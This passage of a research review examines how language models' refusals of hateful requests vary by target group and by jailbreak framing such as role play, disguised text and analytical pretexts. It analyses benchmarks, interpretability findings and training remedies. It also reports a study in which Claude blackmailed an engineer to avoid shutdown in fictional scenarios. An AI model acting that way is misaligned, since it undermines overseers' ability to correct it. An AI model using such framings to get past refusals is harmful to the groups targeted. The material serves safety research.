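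The positive sentences show how much some systems rely on names. Mistral's moderation service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave an average of 0.02. The study has no human ratings to show which system was right, though the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now comparing the systems' results with human ratings. The systems also only labelled text and did not have to decide whether to write it.

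### MiJaBench: 16 groups and 14 models

MiJaBench, by Brito and colleagues, is the largest test of refusals by group, with 43,961 requests. They took 2,000 hateful statements about each group from ToxiGen for 13 groups in English and from a separate dataset for nine groups in Portuguese. Six groups appear in both languages, as does disability, though in different forms. A large Qwen model rewrote each statement as a request for hateful content, using one of 21 kinds of scenario and one of four strategies for getting round refusals. The strategy had a large effect on the results, as the next section describes, while the kind of scenario had little.

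Three language models judged the 615,454 replies by majority vote. In a sample of 2,112 replies, the vote agreed with 91% of human labels in English and 90% in Portuguese. This is good overall, but Brito and colleagues do not report agreement for each group, and it could well vary. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini labelled hateful text with an F1 score of 96 for text about Christians but 75 for text about Asians. Brito and colleagues have 96 human labels per group in each language, enough to estimate the judges' accuracy for each group to within about six percentage points.

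The average defence rate was 25% in English and 24% in Portuguese. The table gives each group's difference from that average, in percentage points:

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12 | +5 |
| LGBTQ+ people | +7 | +3 |
| Muslims | +5 | +2 |
| Latinos | +2 | – |
| Mexicans | +2 | – |
| Jewish people | +1 | +4 |
| Middle Eastern people | 0 | – |
| Asian people | 0 | – |
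| Native peoples | −2 | −1 |
| Women | −3 | +1 |
| Immigrants | – | −3 |
| Chinese people | −6 | – |
| Elderly people | – | −7 |
| Disabled people | −8 | −4 |

The English figure for disabled people combines mental and physical disability, which had almost the same average.

GPT-4o mini had the largest gap between groups. It defended Black people against 54% of the requests and people with mental disabilities against 12%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest defence rate overall, at 58%, but the rate ranged from 75% for Black people to 38% for people with physical disabilities.

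Chance cannot explain gaps of this size, because the margin of error for each group and model is only about two points, but it could explain many of the smaller differences. Brito and colleagues report that 31% of the English differences have confidence intervals that include zero. They also report that no difference changed sign when they resampled the requests. These can't both be true as described, because an interval from resampling includes zero only if the difference changes sign in some of the samples.

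The order of the groups was similar in both languages, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for the seven groups common to both. Only women moved from below average to above it. The gaps were smaller in Portuguese, which the researchers attribute to safety training being mostly in English.

### Did the models memorise whom to protect?

Brito and colleagues conclude that models have memorised protection for certain groups, mainly those prominent in American debates about discrimination. But they inferred which groups the training data covered from how much public attention each group receives, without examining any model's data, and used that inference to explain their results.

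The sizes of Yoder and colleagues' hate speech collections offer a rough check on the explanation that exposure determines protection. The collection for women was by far the largest, but the models defended women less than average in English. For the seven groups that appear in both studies, the rank correlation between collection size and defence rate is only 0.11, though it rises to 0.77 without women. These collections are not refusal training data, so the comparison doesn't refute the explanation, but exposure probably isn't the only factor.

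Differences in the requests could also explain some of the gap. Some of the original statements are fairly mild, such as the claim that Asians can't swim but are good at martial arts. Models might defend disabled people less often because more of the statements about them are mild or don't sound like typical hate speech. Using 2,000 statements per group averages out random differences in severity, but not systematic ones.

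The Portuguese test is the best evidence against this objection, because it used statements from a different dataset and the results for disabled people were still poor. But statements about disability may be milder in both datasets. Having people rate the severity of a sample of statements about each group would be a fairly easy way to check.

Even if the gap is entirely due to which group is targeted, memorised refusals need not be the cause. Pretraining text may discuss racism more often than prejudice against disabled people, which would make models better at recognising racism. The gap would then reflect an uneven notion of harm rather than a memorised list of groups. A strict list would leave the groups missing from it with almost no protection, but Gemini defended even its worst-protected group 38% of the time.

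The evidence therefore supports uneven protection much more strongly than memorisation. However, MiJaBench includes no harmless requests, so its results can't rule out a general tendency in models to avoid writing about some groups.

### Does scale widen the gap?

Brito and colleagues also conclude that larger models protect groups less equally. Their clearest example is Qwen 3, where the standard deviation of defence rates across groups rose from 0.4 percentage points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 6.2 in the 32-billion one. But the smaller model defended against only 2% of requests. With 2,000 requests per group, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so this model shows almost no measurable difference between groups. Even if it favoured some groups as strongly as the larger model in log-odds, its best- and worst-protected groups would differ by only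 about four points.

For all 12 open models, I can compare the gaps on both scales:

| Model | Overall defence rate | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 22 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 25 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 29 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 34 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 21 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 30 | 1.7 |
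| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 32 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2% | 1 | too few refusals |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5% | 7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 6 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | 24 | 1.8 |

The gap is the difference between a model's best- and worst-protected groups. The log-odds come from rounded rates, so they are very approximate for models with low defence rates.

From Gemma 3 4B to 27B, the gap grew by half when measured in percentage points but hardly at all in log-odds. We would expect most of that growth from a higher overall defence rate. The Llama gaps grew on both scales, which is better evidence that model size affects the gap. However, the four Llama models come from three releases, so their training may also differ.

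The Portuguese results also suggest that the gap depends more on the overall defence rate than on model size. Between Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the defence rate fell from 20% to 14%, and the gap fell from 20 points to 13. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that size itself makes models more selective. Larger gaps in percentage points still matter, because they mean a model will write more hateful text about some groups than others.

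### Newer models and the floor on harmful replies

Some newer models rarely comply with hostile prompts, which makes gaps between groups hard to detect. Becker and colleagues sent nine models six prompts, three hostile and three positive or neutral, about each of 34 groups. They sent each prompt on its own and inside two wrappers designed to bypass refusals. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b wrote no hateful text about any group, while Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful replies out of 1,836.

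These results do not show that the two OpenAI models protect all groups equally. Each model received only 27 hostile requests targeting each group, so the true compliance rate for a single group could be as high as about 10%. The models may also have been reacting to the wrappers. GPT-5-nano declined 1,521 requests, but only 918 requests were hostile, so at least 603 of those it declined were not. That is close to the 612 positive or neutral prompts inside wrappers.

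Becker and colleagues found that, among replies that were not refusals, the share of hateful text was highest for religious groups and lowest for disability and sexuality. In MiJaBench, protection was weakest for disabled people, so which groups are least protected may depend on the requests or the models. The two measures are not equivalent, though, because Becker and colleagues excluded refusals from theirs.

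### What invented groups would add

Testing with an invented group could help separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of the request. Calabrese and colleagues point out that a word missing from fine-tuning data may still be familiar from pretraining. An invented name avoids this problem if it doesn't resemble a real one.

Invented groups are difficult to use in these tests because they have no members to hurt, and existing training data is inconsistent about whether a model should refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes "impossible discrimination cases" among the harmless prompts used to reduce false refusals. By contrast, the labelling instructions in *WildGuard* (2024) count a story containing hateful emails to an alien as harmful, because the user could still send the emails to real people. Similarly, a user can redirect an insult about an invented nationality at a real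 one by changing the name.

A tester could present an invented group, such as the "Velani", as real. Each prompt might begin with a neutral sentence describing the Velani as a small ethnic minority in a mountain region, then ask for a generic insult. The tester would repeat the prompts with a well-known group and a rarely mentioned real one, such as Mandaeans, using descriptions of the same length. Another version would say that the Velani are fictional. If the model refuses much more often when the Velani are presented as real, the result depends partly on whether the group appears to exist.

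Besides the usual harmless twins, the test should include requests to insult something that isn't a group of people, such as an invented brand of sofa. The main outcomes would then mean different things:

| Insult about the Velani, presented as real | Comparison | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | It answers the harmless twin and insults the sofa | It has a general rule against demeaning groups of people |
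| Model refuses | It also refuses the harmless twin | It is wary of unfamiliar groups |
| Model refuses | It also refuses to insult the sofa | It reacts to requests for insults, whatever the target |
| Model complies | It refuses the same insult about Mandaeans | It doubts that the Velani exist, or it knows Mandaeans from training |
| Model complies | It also complies for Mandaeans, but refuses for well-known groups | Its protection depends on familiar names |

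A mixed result, such as a refusal rate of 90% for well-known groups and 80% for invented ones, is more likely than any of these. Distinguishing those two rates takes about 200 requests for each type of group. The requests should use at least 20 invented names, because a single name might sound Arabic or Slavic and trigger the model's response to a real group.

The names should also be new for each test. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) warns that a classifier trained on the seven groups in a public test can pass that test and still miss hate against other groups. A test with invented names would have the same problem if developers trained on those names.

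Invented groups could also help explain MiJaBench's results. A tester could replace the targets in the requests about Black people and disabled people with the same invented group. If GPT-4o mini's defence rates stayed near 54% and 12%, the original gap would come mostly from the wording of the requests, but if the rates became similar, it would come mostly from the group names. This test would work only for statements that still make sense after the change.

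In the strongest test of memorisation, a researcher would invent 40 groups, choose 20 at random, and add refusals about those 20 to an open model's training data. If the model then refused more often for these groups than for the others, exposure to the names must have caused the difference, because the groups were chosen at random. Repeating this with 1, 10 and 100 examples per group would show how quickly the difference grows.

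## Testing new framings of the same request

A user who wants an insult about women can ask for it directly, ask for it as a character's line in a story, or say it is for an analytical exercise. The group is already in the model's training data, and the model has probably learned to refuse to write the insult, so only the framing is new. A model with a general notion of harm should decline every version that would produce equally harmful text.

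### Same meaning, same response

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) sets a formal requirement that a model which responds safely to one version of a request must respond safely to every equivalent version. Two versions are equivalent only if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful. For example, a harmful instruction in Welsh should get as safe a response as the same instruction in English.

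One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three Claude 3 models and two Llama 3 models on 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six versions. The safety of these models, all from 2024 or earlier, depended on which version they were given.

It is easy to show that a translation is as harmful as the original request, but harder to show this for a story. A novelist may need a bigot to say something vile so that another character can answer him, and a model that helps with that scene has not failed. But if the scene is only a way to get a joke about women, the user can post the joke on its own. To tell these cases apart, a tester could collect replies from a poorly protected model, remove the framing, and ask people whether the remaining text would demean the group if posted alone. Framings whose replies get similar ratings belong in the same test.

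A model can meet the requirement and still be unsafe. A model that writes every insult in every framing never gives a safe response, so it cannot violate the requirement. A model that refuses everything cannot violate it either. Testers therefore also need the defence rate for each framing, along with matching harmless requests in the same framing, such as a request for a story in which a guest objects to a sexist joke.

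SAGE-Eval's strict score, if applied to framings, would count a request only when the model responds safely to every version of it. Suppose the defence rates are 95% for direct orders, 90% for stories and 60% for analytical exercises. The strict score is then at most 60%, and it could be as low as 45% if the model never fails on two versions of the same request.

### Mismatched generalization

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model might refuse a direct request but comply with the same request in another form. One is competing objectives, where training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model can handle inputs that its safety training didn't cover.

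Pretraining teaches a model to read and write almost every form of text that people have put online, but refusal training covers a much narrower range. If its examples are mostly plain requests, the model may treat a harmful request in an unfamiliar form as just another writing task. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) showed that even natural rewording, with no attempt at evasion, got past refusals in older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

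On this account, greater ability can make a model less safe, because a stronger model can comply with unusual requests that a weaker one doesn't understand. Safety training therefore has to expand as models improve. A high defence rate may also reflect a model's failure to understand the requests. The harmless twins help detect this too, because a model that can't complete the harmless task in some framing probably didn't understand the harmful one either.

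Broomfield and colleagues designed a safeguard based on this idea. A model first restates each request in plain English, the form that refusal training covers best, and the system refuses if the model would refuse the restated version. They report that this significantly increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing false refusals. The safeguard depends on the restatement keeping the harmful part of the request. It also can't help a group if the model often fails to refuse plain requests that target that group.

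### MiJaBench's results by framing

The largest set of results on framing and hate comes from MiJaBench, the test of 14 models from 2024 and 2025 that also compared groups. Brito and colleagues used four families of framing, and the average defence rates differed widely:

| Framing | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised text | 39% | 28% |
| Role play | 30% | 36% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23% | 21% |
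| Analytical exercise | 7% | 12% |

Each prompt also had one of 21 story settings, such as history, mythology or working life. The setting made little difference, with defence rates ranging from 22% to 28% in both languages.

The gap between the best- and worst-defended framings was larger than the gap between groups, on either scale:

| Compared | English, points | English, log-odds | Portuguese, points | Portuguese, log-odds |
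|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framings | 32 | 2.1 | 24 | 1.4 |
| Groups | 20 | 1.1 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Story settings | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.3 |

The log-odds are approximate because they come from rounded rates. Comparing more categories tends to produce a larger gap by chance, which makes the small six-point gap between the 21 settings more convincing. With about 1,240 English prompts per setting, chance could explain a good part of that gap, but it can't explain the gap between framings, which have about 6,500 English prompts each.

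The similar results across settings don't prove that the target's identity triggers the failures whatever the context, though Brito and colleagues take them as proof. The rates for settings average over all groups and models, so large differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Every prompt also had a setting, so the results show that mythology works about as well as history, but not what happens when a user asks for the same text without a story.

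The results for framings have a similar gap. MiJaBench has no direct orders, so testers can't use it to measure how much protection each framing removes. Each hateful statement also appears in only one framing, so testers can't check whether a model that defended against one version of a request would also defend against another. Differences in severity should still mostly average out because each framing has so many statements.

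The 39% for disguised text may overstate how often models refused. MiJaBench's judges count a reply as safe if it changes the subject, so a small model that failed to understand the text would be counted as defending the group. This might also help explain why disguised text had the highest defence rate in English but not in Portuguese, though only if the models misunderstood the English prompts more often, which seems unlikely for most of them.

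The 7% for analytical exercises has the opposite problem. A reply that examines a hateful claim can be hard to distinguish from one that argues for it, and the judges are instructed to count partial help as harmful. The human-labelled sample contains 312 English replies per framing, enough to estimate the judges' accuracy for each framing to within about three points. Even a fairly large error would probably leave analytical exercises with the lowest rate, because the next-lowest is more than three times as high.

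### Do some groups lose more under some framings?

An analytical framing might weaken a model's protection of every group equally, or it might mostly weaken protection for groups that the model already protects poorly. Separate averages for groups and framings do not show which of these is happening.

The additive prediction provides a baseline, as it does for combined groups. A tester measures how far a framing shifts the log-odds of refusal for one group, then applies the same shift to another. In this invented example, the numbers in brackets are log-odds:

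| Target | Direct order | Analytical exercise | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90% (2.20) | 50% (0.00) | −2.20 |
| Disabled people, if the effects add | 80% (1.39) | 31% (−0.81) | −2.20 |
| Disabled people, if they lose more | 80% (1.39) | 15% (−1.73) | −3.12 |

In the last row, the interaction is −3.12 − (−2.20) = −0.92. The middle row has no interaction, even though the refusal rate falls by 49 points for disabled people and 40 for women.

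Detecting an interaction of this size takes about 270 requests for each of the four combinations of group and framing. Writing every request in both framings and for both groups would reduce that number. Testing whether a framing is especially damaging for a combined group, such as Mexican women, takes four targets in two framings, and about four times as many requests in total to detect an interaction of the same size.

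MiJaBench's data could already support such a test for single groups. Brito and colleagues published all the replies, labeled by group and framing, but they don't report results for each combination of the two. Each model received about 500 English prompts per group in each framing. For a model with refusal rates like those in the example, that is usually enough to detect an interaction of about 0.7 between two groups and two framings.

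A fuller analysis would fit all 13 English groups and four framings at once. An additive model would predict the 52 defence rates from 16 parameters, and a standard statistical test can show whether adding interactions between group and framing improves the fit more than chance would. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B are the best candidates for this analysis because their overall defence rates are near 50%.

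If the effects of group and framing on refusal are additive, testers with 41 groups and five framings could measure every group in one framing and a few groups in the others, then predict most of the 205 combinations. If group and framing interact strongly, testers have to measure the riskiest combinations directly.

Interactions between group and framing could also help show whether a model has learned a general notion of harm or a list of protected names. If a model relies on a list, its best-protected groups should lose much of their advantage when a request makes the target clear without naming it, whereas a model that responds to meaning should keep roughly the same gaps between groups. MiJaBench can't test this, because its prompts had to refer clearly to the group in every framing.

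### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model might comply with a reframed request because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate representations of harmfulness and refusal inside Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each word or word fragment in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the end of the user's instruction with the one at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. They included cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

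When a model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the instruction was more like those for harmful requests it refused than those for harmless requests it answered. By the end of the prompt, the reverse was true. The hidden state therefore reflected harm at the end of the instruction and the model's coming decision at the end of the prompt.

The researchers then calculated a direction for each by taking the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of requests. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

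Different directions could still have the same effect, so they also tested what each one caused. They added a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. To label a request harmful, a model therefore had to reply with a word that normally signals agreement.

With the added question, the models normally answered "No" for a harmless request, such as one about making a cake. Pushing the hidden state in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing it in the refusal direction generally did not. This is good evidence that the models' judgement of harm is partly separate from their decision to refuse. The two are still connected, because without the added question, pushing towards harmfulness also made the models refuse harmless requests.

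For some evasive requests, the refusal signal was weak while the harmfulness signal remained strong. Those models had recognised the harm and answered anyway.

*HARC* (2026), which introduces a training method of that name, found the same separation in five families of models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions differed most in the late layers. But *HARC* also reports that successful attacks suppress both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal before the model starts its reply, so a model does not always recognize harm under a new framing. Whether it does may depend on the framing, since disguising hateful text could hide the harm itself, while an academic pretext leaves the harm visible but gives the model a reason to answer.

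The evidence on whether models represent all kinds of harm in the same way is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that one harmfulness direction worked for varied requests, which suggests a shared component. Park and colleagues found a general direction but also a separate signal for hate. Neither study compared hate against one group with hate against another. Both studied open models from 2025 or earlier, so the largest models of late 2026 may work differently.

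If a model recognises the harm in a request and still answers, more examples of what counts as hateful will probably do little good. It needs training that connects recognition to refusal in the new framing. Developers can also use the model's internal signal of harm to detect these requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from this signal that correctly classified 75% of the persuasive requests Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

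Testers can get a rough idea of which step failed by showing the model the same request in a new conversation and asking whether answering it could cause harm:

| Judges the framed request harmful? | Response to the framed request | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Complies | Recognition does not lead to refusal |
| No | Complies | The framing hides the harm from the model |
| No | Refuses | The refusal may depend on surface features |

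Doing this for every group would also help explain MiJaBench's gaps. If GPT-4o mini judged requests about Black people and disabled people equally harmful but refused far fewer of those about disabled people, the gap would come from the decision to refuse. If it judged the requests about disabled people less harmful, it could be applying a different standard of harm to each group, or those requests could be milder.

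The method is imperfect because the added question changes the framing, and a model's stated judgement may differ from its internal one. With an open model, researchers can directly measure the model's internal harmfulness signal for each group and framing.

### What the 2026 system cards report

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. The 2026 cards suggest that leading models respond safely to most harmful requests, but their results give little information about hate against particular groups.

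Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model that differ only in their added safeguards. Anthropic tested the model without those safeguards, on single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages:

| | Without a system prompt | With the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
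| False refusals | 0% | 0.34% |

The system prompt reduced unsafe responses from 5.33% to 0.47%, so anyone who reports a defence rate for this model should say whether they used one. Anthropic grades these replies strictly. Much of the model's shortfall compared with Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs.

Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. In tests on violent extremism, for example, it was slightly more likely to speak as an extremist when the user described the task as academic or historical. Anthropic had noted that Opus 5 was similarly susceptible to fiction and role play. The reviewers found these failures in only some of their tests, and the system prompt partly corrected them.

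This resembles MiJaBench's low defence rate for analytical exercises, but the card gives no rates for individual framings, so the size of the problem could be very different. The card also doesn't cover Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a better test of unfamiliar framings. OpenAI used two other models to write evasive requests, and half of the requests in each test came from a model that had not supplied any training data. That half was held out from training, although the two models may have found similar framings. OpenAI reports high refusal rates, which it attributes to training Astra against such attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

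Another test used attackers that could adapt over several messages and were quite different from those in training. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is similar to the strict score for multiple framings. It did better on this measure than earlier OpenAI models.

These results give some support to the general claim that refusals can extend to new framings. However, the fixed set of evasive requests covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. A model could generalize well on those but less well on hateful jokes, where the line between harmful and harmless text is less clear. The card does mention hate in a test that combines images with text, where Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant.

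## Training refusals that transfer

If a model writes insults about Mexican women, its developer can add refusals of such requests to the training data. This would probably help with that combination, but thousands of others remain, and users can frame each request in many ways. A better remedy would also improve refusals in cases left out of training. Researchers have tested some remedies by leaving out a group, a framing or a type of danger. None of the experiments below left out a combined group, so they don't directly test whether a remedy would extend to one such as Mexican women.

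### Adding more groups and framings

Brito and colleagues tried training a model on more of the requests it fails to refuse. They used direct preference optimization on a Llama model with about one billion parameters. For each hostile prompt, the preferred reply was a refusal from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the rejected reply was hateful text Llama had written.

In the loss formula given earlier, let m be the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair changes the model:

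strength of the change = 1 − σ(m)

This is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0. It falls to 0.12 if m reaches 2 and rises to 0.88 if m drops to −2, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. But the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can fall because hateful text becomes less likely, even if refusals hardly become more likely. And because the preferred reply was always a refusal, nothing in these pairs discourages the model from refusing everything.

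In one experiment, Brito and colleagues removed all prompts about Native Americans from the training data. In the other, they removed all prompts framed as analytical exercises, against which the model was weakest. They then tested the model on the prompts they had removed:

| Left out of training | Defence rate before | Defence rate after | Odds of a safe reply multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans | 32% | 73% | 6 |
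| Analytical exercises | 6% | 39% | 10 |

The sampling error is only about two percentage points for the roughly 2,000 prompts about Native Americans, so the improvement is real. The improvement on the left-out framing was even larger when measured in odds, but the model still wrote hateful text for 61% of those prompts.

The model may have learned a more general notion of harm, or it may have become more likely to refuse requests in general. The experiments included no harmless prompts, so their results fit either explanation. Suppose the original model refused 2% of harmless requests about Native Americans. If training only made it more likely to refuse, with the same d′, it would now refuse about 17% of them. The same calculation for analytical exercises gives 22%. False refusal rates well below these would show that the model had become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless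 ones.

The model may also have learned to recognise the style of the prompts. One Qwen model wrote them all from the same instructions, so the prompts about Native Americans probably sounded much like the others. The result for the left-out framing is some evidence against this explanation, but the same Qwen model wrote those prompts too.

Native Americans were also a fairly easy test of transfer, because the other groups include Black people, Latinos, Mexicans and several more defined by race or nationality. Yoder and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers transferred better between groups that shared an attribute. Leaving out people with mental disabilities and people with physical disabilities together would be a harder test. The defence rate for the groups that stayed in training would also help show how much of the protection transferred. If that rate also rose to about 75%,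 nearly all of the protection transferred to Native Americans, but if it rose to 99%, much of it did not.

### Teaching a model to reason about safety

Training on more refusals does not always help models refuse harmful requests in new framings. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models on direct refusals, using first 800 harmful requests and then 5,000. With the larger set, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 45.5% of harmful requests in role-play framings, up from 31.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 55% to 70%. Both models improved on reworded requests, however. The larger set also contained proportionally more helpful answers, which may have made the models more willing to comply.

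Their alternative, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, adds reasoning to the training examples. To generate this reasoning, they gave GPT-4o each harmful request with written guidelines telling it to work in steps, reflect on them, rate their safety from 0 to 1 and base its answer on the rating. One Llama model then filtered out reasoning that ignored the guidelines, and another filtered out answers that were not refusals. The researchers removed the guidelines from the prompts before training, so the trained model had to learn to reason this way without instructions, and users see only its final answer.

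The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after training on the larger set. Only the first type resembled the training requests.

| Type of request | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role play | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Disguised text | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Reworded | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
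| Persuasive appeal | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| Written by an automated attacker | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Reasoning helped with every type of request, but much less with the last two. When the researchers added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios to the prompt, the automated attacker's success rate fell to 14% for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one. Because they wrote that guideline after studying the successful attacks, this result does not show how the models would handle unanticipated attacks.

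In a smaller experiment, a model trained to reason but not to reflect complied with 30% of role-play requests, about the same as a model trained on direct refusals. Training it to reflect on its reasoning and rate it lowered this to 11%, but in one example the model gave its plan a safety rating of 0 and still carried it out. Requiring the answer to follow from the rating lowered compliance to 4.5%. The model therefore had to learn both to judge harm and to act on that judgement, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

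The gains were smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. The success rate of persuasive appeals fell only from 32% to 26%, while two methods that act on a model's internal activity lowered it to 4% and 2%. Wang and colleagues also checked that their models could still write code, do mathematics and use tools, but those tests would not reveal false refusals.

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy. According to Yuan and colleagues, a reasoning model first receives a request together with the policy for that type of harm, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so that it has to recall the policy. Reinforcement learning follows.

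A written policy could protect people defined by any combination of attributes, which would cover far more groups than a developer could list in examples. But the model also has to apply the policy when a request doesn't look harmful. In the published excerpts of its reasoning about fireworks, o3 treated the neutrally worded question as a technical calculation and discussed the policy only for the blunter version. This one pair of requests shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

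### Do reasons transfer better than examples?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared examples with and without reasons for a different kind of misbehaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They then measured how often it misbehaved after different training:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
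|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or word fragment. In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the training differs considerably from the test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve the audit results. The model trained to give advice did best overall.

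The reasons may not be the whole explanation. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. The rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways besides adding better reasons.

If refusals behave similarly, a model trained on MiJaBench prompts could score very well on MiJaBench without protecting groups better elsewhere, so developers should test the model on prompts from another source. Training on related tasks, such as advising a user whose colleague tells jokes about Mexican women, might transfer better than training on thousands more refusals. This is a guess based on a very different kind of misbehaviour.

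Kutasov and colleagues also had some success with more varied training. They added software tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to harmful chat requests, without changing the requests themselves. The tools were of no use for answering, but this training still produced a small but significant improvement in the blackmail scenarios and similar ones.

Training a model on other documents before refusal training may also affect what it learns from the refusal examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then generalize to different values, depending on the specification. Such documents might help teach a model a general rule against demeaning people rather than a list of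 protected groups. Nobody appears to have tried this for hate speech.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, in which some carefully made data transferred to some tests in older models. But it is a good reason to test whether training with reasons transfers to a new group or framing, rather than assume it does.

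Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model's written reasoning may therefore become a less reliable guide to why it refused, so developers will need to rely more on held-out tests and measurements of internal activity.

### Consistency between two versions of a request

Consistency training starts from two prompts that should lead to the same behaviour. In the method that Han and colleagues developed, a frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives a direct harmful request that it would refuse. The copy in training, called the student, receives the same request in a role-play framing and writes a reply. For each token in the reply, the researchers calculate

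log π_student(token | role-play request) − log π_teacher(token | direct request)

where both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. Suppose the student begins with "Sure", which has a probability of 60% after the role-play request but 1% after the direct one. The difference is log 60, or 4.1, so training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student instead begins with "Sorry", with probabilities of 20% and 90%, the difference is −1.5 and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

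An older method records the teacher's refusals once and trains the student to copy them. Han and colleagues tested both methods on harmful requests left out of training, against an attacker that they trained separately for each model. The table shows how many of 83 requests the attacker eventually got the model to answer:

| Model | Original model | Copying refusals | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
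| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 95% | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% |

The average for copying is about 10% here and 5% or 13% elsewhere in the paper, but the new method's average is lower in each case. The left-out requests used the same broad kind of framing as the training data: role play and invented scenarios. The results therefore show good transfer to new harmful requests and new wording, but provide little evidence about transfer to analytical exercises or disguised text.

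The new method also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 81% to 59% and its score on difficult science questions from 57% to 38%. The mathematics score of gpt-oss-20b fell from 91% to 88% after the new method, but to 7% after copying refusals.

Han and colleagues tested transfer to new types of danger with SAGE-Eval's questions about unnoticed hazards. They trained models on facts about medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, then tested them on facts about animals, children and the outdoors. This time the teacher had the relevant safety fact in its system prompt and the student did not. The new method beat copying the teacher's answers in two of the three models and did about as well in the third.

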